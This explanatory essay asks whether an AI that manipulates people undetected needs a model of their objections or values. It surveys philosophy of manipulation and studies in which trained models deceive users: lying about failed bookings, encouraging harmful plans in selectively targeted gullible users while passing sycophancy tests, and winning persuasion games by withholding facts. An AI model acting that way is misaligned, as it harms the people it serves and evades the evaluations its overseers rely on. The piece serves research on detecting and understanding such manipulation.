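# What deceiving and steering people requires an AI to know about their objections

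## Manipulation, informed objection and the question to be answered

Manipulation is influence that works by tricking people, pressing them or getting around their judgement, rather than by offering reasons they can assess. It is one form of steering, which means changing what people believe, want or do in the direction of the influencer's goal, by any means short of force. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). It came up mostly in neighbouring debates, such as whether a manipulated patient can consent to treatment, whether advertisers tamper with desire and, lately, whether software can manipulate its users. Most of this work concerns what manipulation is and when it is wrong. How much a manipulator has to know about its targets is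 a separate question, and it gets harder when the manipulator also wants to escape notice, because that seems to require some grasp of what people would mind.

Suppose a newspaper's subscription page offers a trial month for one euro. Under the price is a line of small grey text beside a box that the publisher has already ticked. Anyone who leaves the box ticked moves to the full annual price when the trial ends.

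The publisher may know how visitors react to the ticked box. Its designers show the ticked box to half of them and an empty box to the rest, and count how many in each half end up paying for the year. Such counts are enough to build a reaction model, which predicts what a person will do next when shown a given message or design, even if the publisher doesn't know why people react that way. Changing a default is likely to affect what people do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite organ-donor forms, where a change of default greatly raises registrations, and attribute this to inertia and the effort of changing a setting.

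The publisher may also know what visitors notice. Perhaps they read the price and the button and skip the grey line. The publisher can't learn this from sales figures, which are the same whether a person who left the tick in place read the line or never saw it. It would have to track where people look or question them afterwards.

A person's informed objection is the objection they would raise if they understood how, and to what end, someone was influencing them. Suppose a subscriber learns that the publisher ticked the box before she arrived, kept it ticked because ticked pages earn more, and knows that they earn more because people overlook the line. Any objection she would then raise is her informed objection. An objection model has to predict who would raise such objections, to which influence, and after learning what. For example, a reader who wanted the annual plan anyway may not mind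 the charge but still resent the experiment.

People can react the same way to two defaults and object to only one of them. A pre-ticked box on a donor register and one on the subscription page might get much the same rate of compliance, through the same inertia, yet people who learned how each one works could easily forgive the first and not the second. (Some would forgive neither. Carroll and colleagues note the view that even a beneficial default overrides a person's deliberation.) The publisher could not tell from the compliance rate which default people would forgive, but it could ask them. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, where a platform might ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, or whether they approve of a change in themselves once it has happened. They add that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with some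 of the answers, and warn that asking people whether a system has changed their behaviour can itself make them more likely to say yes.

Last, the publisher might know its subscribers' reflective values, meaning what they would endorse after full information and careful thought, though philosophers disagree about what that thought must involve. These values can differ from an informed objection in either direction. A subscriber who understands how the charge came about and is furious that day may decide a month later that she values the paper and would never have got round to renewing. Another who shrugged at the charge may come to think that no business should make its money from customers' inattention.

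### What each account of manipulation asks of the manipulator

The best-known modern account treats manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Susser and colleagues think information technology suits this kind of influence unusually well, since surveillance reveals people's weak points and an interface can adjust to them in real time. Such a manipulator has to know how people react and what they notice, including what they would notice if they went looking. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover a manipulation feel "played", which sounds like an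 informed objection, but the feeling comes afterwards and the definition does not require the manipulator to have foreseen it.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) argues that manipulation is often perfectly visible. In one of his cases, a father spends a whole weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products and, though she knows exactly why, begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman is not manipulating a buyer who sees through his ploy. He thinks that whether the salesman is manipulating should not depend on what the buyer notices. Susser and colleagues had anticipated the overt cases, and suspect that the manipulator in them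 is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing.

That defence seems strained for the baby advertisements, where the profit motive is plain to everybody. But whether or not they count as manipulation, they bear on what a manipulator has to know, because they keep working after their target has seen through them. Steering people therefore does not always depend on staying undetected. It does when discovery would lead someone to act, whether or not that person is the target. The publisher, for example, has to worry about consumer regulators and journalists as well as subscribers. For the rest of the argument, an influence is undetected when neither the target nor anyone else who would act on it understands it for what it is.

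A different family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that to manipulate is to try to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. Iago, who talks Othello into jealousy of a faithful wife, is the standard example. But whose norms are these? On Noggle's early account they are the manipulator's own, a point that Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, explains by analogy with lying: what makes someone a liar is departing from what he himself takes to be true. So Iago needs a view of his own about which suspicions are warranted, along with a good sense of what will set Othello off. He does not need to know what Othello would endorse on reflection.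 (Other philosophers, Jason Hanna among them, want the norms to be objective, in which case the manipulator might not need a view of them at all.)

Gregory Whitfield's definition of manipulation does require the manipulator to hold a belief about the target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, the manipulator tries to make someone act in a way that departs from what the manipulator believes to be that person's will, using methods that keep the manipulator's own intentions obscure and deniable. This is closer to an objection model than anything in Noggle or Susser, but the belief concerns what the person wants now, and a rough idea of that would be enough.

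Pressure is the remaining family. In an early treatment, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug he is not convinced he needs because his doctor has made clear that refusal would upset her. Nagging and emotional blackmail work the same way. The influencer has to know what the target wants to avoid enough to give in, and usually already knows the target's objection, having met it as resistance. Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account tries to unify pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is giving in against one's own better judgement. That makes the target's judgement the standard, at least for pressure, but a teenager who nags for a phone can get his parents to act against their judgement without any theory of what they value.

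Klenk's own proposal requires the least knowledge, since it allows someone to manipulate a person while wholly ignorant of what that person would object to. He holds that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. People who care about the target's good can therefore manipulate, as parents do when they get a child to act without caring whether the child sees the reasons. Someone who cares nothing for the target's good can also avoid manipulating. Klenk's example is a marketer whose poster sets out the actual benefits of a new medicine, but who gives no thought to the aims of passers-by.

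None of these accounts makes knowledge of informed objections a requirement for manipulation itself. If a manipulator needs that knowledge, it must be to avoid getting caught.

### The argument from staying undetected

A tempting argument says that it does:

1. An agent that steers people and stays undetected has to predict their informed objections.
2. Informed objections express reflective values.
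3. So an agent that steers people undetected has to hold a model close to a model of their reflective values.

(1) rests on the idea that nobody can hide everything. The publisher has to show a price and some terms, and decide what to put in large type and what to put in grey. If it misjudges what people mind, it will leave what they object to in plain view, or hide something harmless and look dishonest when a customer finds it. It also has to judge this separately for each audience, since a regulator will learn things that a subscriber never will.

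Premise (2) relies on the fact that both ideas concern how a person would respond if she were better informed. Someone who understands how an influence works and what it is for will, when she objects, appeal to things that matter to her, such as her money or not being made a fool of. However, the premise depends heavily on the word "express". A person can understand an influence without thinking carefully about it, as the furious subscriber showed, and her objection reveals what she refuses but not most of what she wants. The same problems affect the phrase "close to" in (3), so anyone who relies on the argument needs to explain how close.

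Even if the argument succeeds, it would establish only that the manipulator knows something about what people value, and one can know that without caring about it. Klenk describes a politician who finds that voters care a lot about saving the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her, though she does not care about it at all. Klenk counts this as manipulation and points out that the voters might not have chosen her had they known of her indifference. Her knowledge of their concern is accurate, but she uses it in the way Claudia Mills says manipulators use reasons, as "causal levers".

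An AI system, like the politician, could use a good model of what people value to steer them without caring about those values. If staying undetected does not require such a model, a much cruder system could also steer people unnoticed, and a system's lack of any grasp of human values would not be evidence that it is harmless.

### The shallow alternative

The rival view grants an influencer far less:

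1. People's biases and habits of attention are regular enough that an agent can find what moves them by trying variants and keeping the ones that work.
2. Many influences found this way escape notice without anyone having planned it, and when one does not, the complaints and cancellations that follow count against it in the same record.
3. So an agent can steer people undetected with a reaction model alone.

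The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sort of agent that (1) calls for, an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and selects whatever increases the behaviour its owner wants, such as purchases or votes. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Whether the algorithm itself manipulates is disputed, since some accounts of manipulation require an intention. The dispute hardly affects the question of what the algorithm must know, because it steers people either way.

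As for (2), cognitive biases mostly operate through mental processes that psychologists think of as fast, automatic and closed to introspection, so people are unlikely to notice an influence that works through them. The algorithm only has to drop the variants that lose customers, and doesn't need to represent the fact that people would mind.

There is some evidence that real systems behave like this, but it is limited. Carroll and colleagues observe that the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next, having learned to exploit such content because it holds attention. They add that the way users share things and the supply of such posts probably also contribute, and they stress that outsiders can rarely test the question because the companies keep the systems private. The example also counts somewhat against the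 rival view. Users and companies noticed the clickbait, and the companies took explicit steps to push it down the rankings, so steering learned from reactions alone was effective there but did not stay undetected. Carroll and colleagues expect subtler influence, spread over many small steps, to be harder to spot.

The two arguments differ on objections that nobody has raised yet. A subscriber who never finds out about the ticked box never complains, so the publisher's records don't distinguish her from one who would not have minded. Defenders of the rival view can answer that the publisher doesn't need to tell the two apart if neither finds out. This answer works as long as next month's visitors resemble last month's. It is weaker when a regulator asks to see the design files, because the publisher has never tested how regulators respond.

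## Steering people by learning only how they react

The rival view rests on reinforcement learning, a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. A program tries an action, receives a score for the result (the reward), and gradually comes to favour actions that have scored well. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study of software that helps people change their health habits, lists the method's advantages. The program learns which messages work by sending them, it can account for a user's state and how a message will change it, and it keeps adapting as long as it goes on experimenting. Developers have used reinforcement learning to coach people to brush their teeth, exercise and quit smoking. The procedure works whether or not users would welcome the result.

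Applied to the newspaper's two subscription pages, it runs like this:

1. Show each page to some visitors and count how many end up paying for the year.
2. Work out the share who paid for each page.
3. Show the page with the higher share to most new visitors, and the other page to a few, in case the early result was luck or people's habits change.
4. Add the new results to the counts and return to step 2.

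Suppose the program splits its first 2,000 visitors evenly. Of the 1,000 who see the empty box, 30 pay, and of the 1,000 who see the ticked box, 90 do. The program then shows the ticked page to 95% of the next 10,000 visitors. If the rates hold, 855 of those 9,500 people pay, along with 15 of the 500 who see the empty box. That makes 870 subscribers, compared with 600 from an even split. The program now stores only four numbers, which are 1,500 showings and 45 sales for the empty page, and 10,500 showings and 945 sales for the ticked page.

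The ticked box brings in six extra subscribers per hundred visitors, but those four numbers don't show why. Perhaps all six wanted the annual plan and would otherwise have put off choosing it, or perhaps they all overlooked the grey line and would be furious to learn how they were signed up. The program would choose the ticked box just as quickly in either case.

The publisher could feed complaints into the reward, as the rival view suggests, by letting each refund cancel a sale. If two of the six spot the charge on a bank statement and get their money back, the ticked page still scores seven per hundred against the empty page's three, so the program keeps showing it. It would lose its lead only if all six asked for refunds. A publisher worried about its reputation could make each complaint count for more than one sale, but somebody would have to decide how much more without guidance from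 the counts.

### Fitting a model of people's choices, then training against it

Testing on real people is slow when there are many variants, or when the best next move depends on everything that came before. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided this by training against a model of the players. They first trained a small neural network on records of people playing simple games, to predict each player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and rewards. This network is a reaction model in the strict sense. They then froze it and trained another program, the adversary, to push the network's simulated choices towards a target. They tested the adversary on real people only after its training was over.

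In one game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiley face if they won a cent. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make players prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it could not simply make the target square pay more often. The researchers fitted a network to 484 earlier players and tried the adversary on 157 new ones, who picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from players with no preference.

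The adversary did this largely through timing. Players saw only the result for the square they chose, so the adversary placed wins on the unwanted square when the network predicted the player was about to choose the other one. This let it use up its quota without the player seeing those wins. It also placed many wins on the target square at the start and fewer later, since a few were enough to keep people there. When a player strayed, it briefly increased the wins on the target square again.

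Nobody had told the adversary to hide anything. It hid the wins because that changed people's choices, which supports the rival view's claim that learning what works is enough to produce some concealment. However, the rules of the game kept players from seeing the result of the unchosen square. The players also had little to object to, since they had signed a consent form for a task that paid 40 cents plus their winnings. The experiment measured what they chose, not what they would have said about the scheme.

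The other two games support the same conclusion. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person playing. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more errors, and the average number of errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

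The other was a ten-round game of trust. In each round a human investor received 20 units and passed any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that part, and the trustee returned as much as it liked. The adversary played the trustee. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round returned nothing. A person who played this way would seem like a con artist with a shrewd understanding of trust, but the adversary had only a network that predicted how much people invest after various repayments. The same network was also useful for treating people fairly. When the researchers used it to train a trustee that aimed for equal earnings, that trustee shrank the gap between the players.

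These networks were tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues considered sizes between three and ten units. George, Iyer and colleagues, who study the same kind of adversary in order to detect it, find in *Attractor Inversion* that four units are enough to model people's choices. A network may still have to track something like trust to predict investments well. Defenders of the rival view can accept this, because tracking how willing someone is to invest is very different from predicting what that person would say on learning that the trustee planned to keep everything in round ten.

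The two-stage method has since moved closer to commercial use. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how users engage with recommended items and is then used to train a second system. When the researchers changed users' five-star ratings in a category they liked to one star, the simulator's predictions changed to match.

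### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot that collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a conversation gets the same kind of signal as the publisher. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a developer trained a language model directly on that signal. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and give the ratings. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards those with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

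Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

- Users of a therapy chatbot described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and gave better ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- A booking assistant ran into an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
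- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme.

In these runs every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, but in real therapy many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. A short background text implied that some users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and these users rewarded validation. It implied that the rest were independent, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. The exact wording of the text did not matter, and the effect held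 when it did not call these users gullible.

If the program running the publisher's test keeps separate counts for each kind of visitor, it can find that one page works best on students and another on pensioners. A language model can do something similar without explicit categories, because anything in the text that goes along with better ratings for a certain kind of reply can become a cue for that kind of reply.

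This targeting also made the behaviour hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as it had before training. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model discard harmful conversations before each round. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model began discouraging users in subtler ways. In an example from *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll's (2024) talk on the same work, the model tells a user who wants tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring.

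This is weaker evidence than the games that a reaction model is enough, because a language model has already learned a great deal about people from text. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. Carroll's talk describes its notes on a man addicted to methamphetamine, which included a plan to make him feel understood and leave out the negative consequences. If those notes reflect what produced the reply, the model was representing the man's feelings as well as his rating. Williams and colleagues caution that such notes can misrepresent how a model arrives at its answer, and they suspect that much of the reasoning is a justification that developed for behaviour the training had already rewarded. Either way, the approval signal was enough to bring out manipulation and aim it at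 particular people, but the experiment doesn't show whether a system that started out ignorant of people could have learned to manipulate them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to testing whether learning the reasons behind a reaction helps. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. One method kept whichever message most of the audience preferred. The other also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought of the messages. In direct comparisons between the two methods, learning the thoughts raised the win rate by only 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media, averaged over the two models. Harmful content, such as misrepresenting the product, increased in nine of ten comparisons with the untrained models, though often from a low base. With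 one model, for example, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under the simpler method.

So predicted thoughts added little to a record of preferences. But a simulated shopper doesn't know which of two pitches misrepresents the product, so its thoughts about them are not informed objections. El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%.

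Later work found that the relationship between a model's size and how much it exploits users depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reused three of the settings from Williams and colleagues with eleven models, all small by 2026 standards. They made half the users exploitable and measured how much worse the models treated those users than the others. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the settings about harmful advice and politics (+0.81 and +0.72).

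Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the role that the prompt gives the model, and partly to how the model can recognise an exploitable user. The therapy prompts state the user's traits outright. In the other two settings, the model has to infer from the style of a message that the writer wants validation or holds entrenched views. The smallest models may be unable to do this. If so, learning selective manipulation from feedback does require some skill at reading people, though it would still be skill at predicting a rating. The training method also compares several replies to the same message, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces fairly often, and the model's earlier safety training works against manipulation.

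None of these experiments trained a model on real people's ratings, but studies of real users suggest that such ratings would have a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving someone, and that users trusted the flattering models more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. A developer who recorded only which chatbot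 people chose would miss this difference between feeling understood and finding the advice useful.

### Selection in place of a model

A manipulator can sometimes avoid predicting who would object by letting people sort themselves. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) examines emails that promise a share of a stolen fortune. These emails mention Nigeria so often that the country's name has become a warning sign. On one website that collects them, 51% name Nigeria and another 34% name some other West African country. This is puzzling, because scammers who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could surely claim to be from somewhere else.

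Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes a lot of work. If each victim brings a net gain G and each failed correspondence costs C, answering everyone is profitable only when the share of real victims among them exceeds C/(G + C). If a victim is worth $2,000 and a failed correspondence costs $20, the scammer needs about one victim in every hundred replies. Suppose he writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually send money. If a plausible email draws 50,000 replies, including 80 of those 100, he collects $160,000 but wastes nearly $1 million of labour on people who back out. If an absurd email draws 500 replies, including 40 of the 100, he collects $80,000 and wastes about $9,000 of labour.

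Anyone likely to see through the story deletes the email, and the scammer never has to work out who these people are or what would make them suspicious. He doesn't even have to understand why absurd emails pay better, since Herley thinks attackers probably find the best strategy by trial and error. (The explanation fits the emails neatly, but Herley infers it from a model and does not have the scammers' accounts.)

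The people who drop out are the ones who would have objected in time. Those who remain include the victims, who will object most strongly once they understand what has happened. The scammer can tolerate this because he is hard to reach; in Herley's model, the risk of arrest is negligible. Customers know where to find the publisher, however. Visitors who read the grey line and dislike it untick the box or leave, so a larger share of the remaining customers are people who missed the line.

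Something like this may already be happening with chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who come to see a chatbot's flattery as manipulation stop conversing with it and use it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating conversations, the remaining ratings will increasingly come from people who like being flattered, and a developer could mistake this shift for growing satisfaction.

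Evolution can fit a deception to its victims without anyone planning it. An estimated third of orchid species, 6,500 to 8,000, attract pollinators by simulating a reward they don't provide, according to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*. Most imitate the general look or smell of flowers that offer food, but orchids in at least 22 genera imitate female insects. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* describes the Australian hammer orchids, which exploit a family of wasps whose females live mostly underground and come up to mate. A female perches on low vegetation and releases a scent, and a patrolling male carries her off. The orchid has a hinged petal about the size of the female and gives off a similar scent. The male pollinates the flower when he tries to mate with the petal.

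Orchids that attract male wasps evolve through a feedback loop like the publisher's, with seeds in place of sales. Plants vary slightly in scent, males visit those that smell more like a female, and those plants leave more offspring. Over many generations, this gives an organism with no nervous system a nearly perfect copy of a chemical signal. The scent carries accurate information about what male wasps respond to, but it would be a stretch to say that the orchid models the wasp. And since wasps presumably have no informed objections, the orchid shows only how closely a trick can fit its victims when nobody understands them.

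### Where learning from reactions breaks down

That close fit is also limited to particular pollinators. Sexually deceptive orchids often have a single pollinator species, according to *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida*, and *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* reports that all five Australian *Cryptostylis* species share the same one. If that insect disappeared, the scent would no longer attract a pollinator, and the plants could adapt to another only by repeating the same slow process.

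Dezfouli and colleagues measured a similar fragility. An adversary they trained against a standard learning algorithm steered it to the target square 73% of the time, but the adversary trained on human data managed only 55% against that algorithm. The one trained on the algorithm reached 58% against their model of human players. The 55% and 58% are both close to the 50% expected with no influence. Even the adversary trained on human data did better against simulated humans (76%) than real ones (70%), perhaps because the volunteers came from a different pool than the players in the earlier data. More fundamentally, they note that an adversary is likely to push people into situations absent from the original records, where the network's predictions are poor. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* likewise presents its simulator as a useful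 stand-in for the reward, not an infallible predictor of human behaviour.

More trials could improve a poor prediction, but trials on people take time and money, and sometimes use up victims. Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible to train the adversary directly on humans, and their training runs went up to a million steps. The problem is worse for Herley's scammer, who faces what Herley calls a Catch-22. If victims are rare, he can't profit without an accurate way of recognising them, and he can only learn to recognise them from many examples. Herley thinks a very accurate method might need hundreds. If one person in a million is a possible victim, a country of 200 million contains 200 of them.

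Yet the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to find a minority of 2%. Its situation was easier, mainly because 2% is not that rare and simulated users are available in any number. A failed attempt also led only to a bad rating, which makes a chatbot more like a sender of spam than a scammer who must correspond with everyone who replies. Failure has worse consequences in the newspaper's dealings with a regulator. A publisher can find out what visitors dislike by showing a page to 10,000 of them and losing a few sales. It can't find out the same way which design files would lead to a fine, because each trial risks the fine and there may be only one regulator to try.

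A system that learns only from reactions also cannot learn from harm that comes after the reward or never affects the person giving it. The booking assistant got a thumbs-up while the user still believed that the ticket existed. Williams and colleagues note that people would probably discover such lies eventually, and a human agent who wanted to keep his job would consider what would happen when the customer tried to check in. But the simulated conversations lasted only two turns, so the discovery never counted against the lie. The researchers also tried training over up to ten turns, but this was unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. Training over longer periods could also teach a system to avoid lies that come to light, if somebody records the customer's complaint and connects it to the conversation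 that caused it.

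## Experiments on persuading people without working out what they value

A language model has learned so much from text that it may not need trial and error to persuade people. It might simply produce the sort of argument that usually works, or it might work out what the person it is talking to believes and wants, and choose its words accordingly. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to distinguish these two methods and tested it on human volunteers and o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers.

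Psychologists usually test theory of mind with questions about a story. In one, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. The right answer takes little insight into Sally's mind, because people generally look for things where they last saw them. Moore and colleagues wanted a task that such rules of thumb could not solve. The player would have to find out what someone else knows and wants, then use that to change what that person does.

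### A game in which telling everything loses

In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals on a policy question, such as how to govern language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things, for example the safety of the models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things. A proposal gains a point for every known effect that fits the target's preferences and loses one for every known effect that goes against them, and the target picks the proposal with the most points.

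In the researchers' example, the target likes safety, speed and trust. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target initially prefers C. The target doesn't know four facts: A raises speed, B raises speed, B raises trust and C lowers safety. The table fills in the five known effects in a simple way that fits the rules.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What it doesn't know | Points at the start | Points after two facts | Points after all four |
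|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises speed, no effect on trust | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing that A raises speed and that C lowers safety. Neither fact is enough alone. If the target learns only about A, then A and C tie at one point each. If it learns only about C, all three proposals tie at zero. In the first version of the game, the target is a computer program that breaks ties in favour of whichever proposal it initially preferred, so it would stay with C in both cases. If the persuader discloses everything, the target moves to B.

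The target would therefore choose B if it were fully informed, and the persuader can win only by telling the truth selectively. A person in the target's place who later saw the whole table could fairly object.

Disclosing facts at random rarely works either. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two spoil the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader draws six facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of avoiding both spoilers is (7/9)⁶, or about 22%. If the persuader avoids both spoilers, the chance of drawing both helpful facts is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶, or about 34%. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5% chance of winning, and no other number of draws gives a higher chance.

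Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and what it liked, and could win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader saw neither and had to ask.

### Against a program, o3 told too much and asked too little

The program in the first experiment answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when new facts changed the points, so charm and eloquence had no effect. When the program's mind was hidden, human persuaders won 29% of their games and o3 won 6%, no better than chance. When it was revealed, o3 won 65% and humans won 22%. Each figure comes from about 200 games.

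In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game on average and asked 4.7 questions about what the target knew or wanted. The humans disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. In one published conversation, o3 opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust. It repeated the pitch twice before asking whether the target liked these things, and the target disliked both. The researchers had varied the targets' values at random, so a general sense of what people care about was not much use with targets who wanted things that hardly anyone wants, such as lower student achievement and less satisfied teachers.

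The human results come from the team's earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which 124 volunteers and o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, played against the program. The model won 78% of its games in the revealed condition but did no better than chance in the hidden one, mainly because it didn't ask the target what it knew and preferred. The researchers then changed the instructions in small batches of 20 games. A hint that asking might help made little difference. The model won 60% of the time after seeing an example of a winning game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly on every turn between asking and disclosing.

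This suggests that o1-preview could use the answers but seldom sought them, a weakness that a developer might be able to fix. But models without o1-preview's extra reasoning asked more questions under the changed instructions and won no more often.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 has at most an associative theory of mind, meaning that it links cues about a person to moves that tend to go with those cues, without representing how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. That is close to a reaction model, except that the cues may include what the person says about their own mind. The researchers also allow for other explanations. o3 may have trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it has learned. It may also do badly against a partner that volunteers no information, because it learned mostly from text by people who cooperate when they talk.

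### Against people, o3 succeeded anyway

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets. Each target received a set of values to role-play, along with the same partial information, and earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a short survey. Both experiments used human and AI persuaders.

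| Target | Target's mind | o3 won | Human persuaders won | Games (o3, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | About 200 each |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | About 200 each |
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

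o3 had won 6% of its games against the program in the hidden condition, but it won about half against people, while asking them almost nothing. It averaged 0.4 questions per game with the role-players and 0.6 with people who had their own values. Its lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition was not statistically significant in either experiment, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, so the safe reading is that o3 did about as well as they did.

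Part of this success may have been goodwill. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen given the facts that each persuader disclosed to the role-players. In the hidden condition it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. But when two proposals tied, a human target was free to choose the one the persuader wanted. Across both conditions, the role-players made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and one that was better for them in 19%. They almost never did worse. It is hard to call this manipulation, since some of the targets were simply being agreeable and lost nothing by it.

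The figures for people also rest on a small part of the data. The researchers had planned 200 games per condition but lowered this to 100 when too many participants dropped out. They also excluded every game in which the target's first choice, made before any conversation, was not the best one by the target's own values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with role-players and 224 of the 370 with people who had their own values. In that last group, it removed 125 of o3's 166 games, leaving 18 in the revealed condition, so o3's 94% there represents 17 wins.

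Some of these results depend on how the researchers analyzed the data. They tested seven hypotheses in each experiment, which made it likelier that some result would look significant by luck. They therefore also report results after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard. With people who had their own values, revealing the target's mind seemed to help o3 more than it helped human persuaders (p = 0.043), but this was no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.129). The p-value for o3's lead over humans in the revealed condition rose from 0.013 to 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between o3's 43% and 94% remained significant after the correction but disappeared when the researchers put the excluded games back in. With the role-players, o3 did not do significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, whichever games the researchers counted.

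Putting the excluded games back made o3's lead over human persuaders firmer. With those games included, o3 beat the humans in both conditions of the third experiment, even after the correction.

The exclusions may also have made knowing people's values look more useful than it was. In the third experiment, the revealed condition showed the persuader the target's survey answers, and the researchers kept only the games in which those answers matched the target's first choice. In 60% of the completed games, they did not match. Inattention probably explains some of these mismatches, since half the role-players also failed to pick the best proposal, even though their values were written on the screen. Still, a persuader who relied on a survey of people's values would often have been wrong about which proposal the target favoured.

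### What o3 may have known without asking

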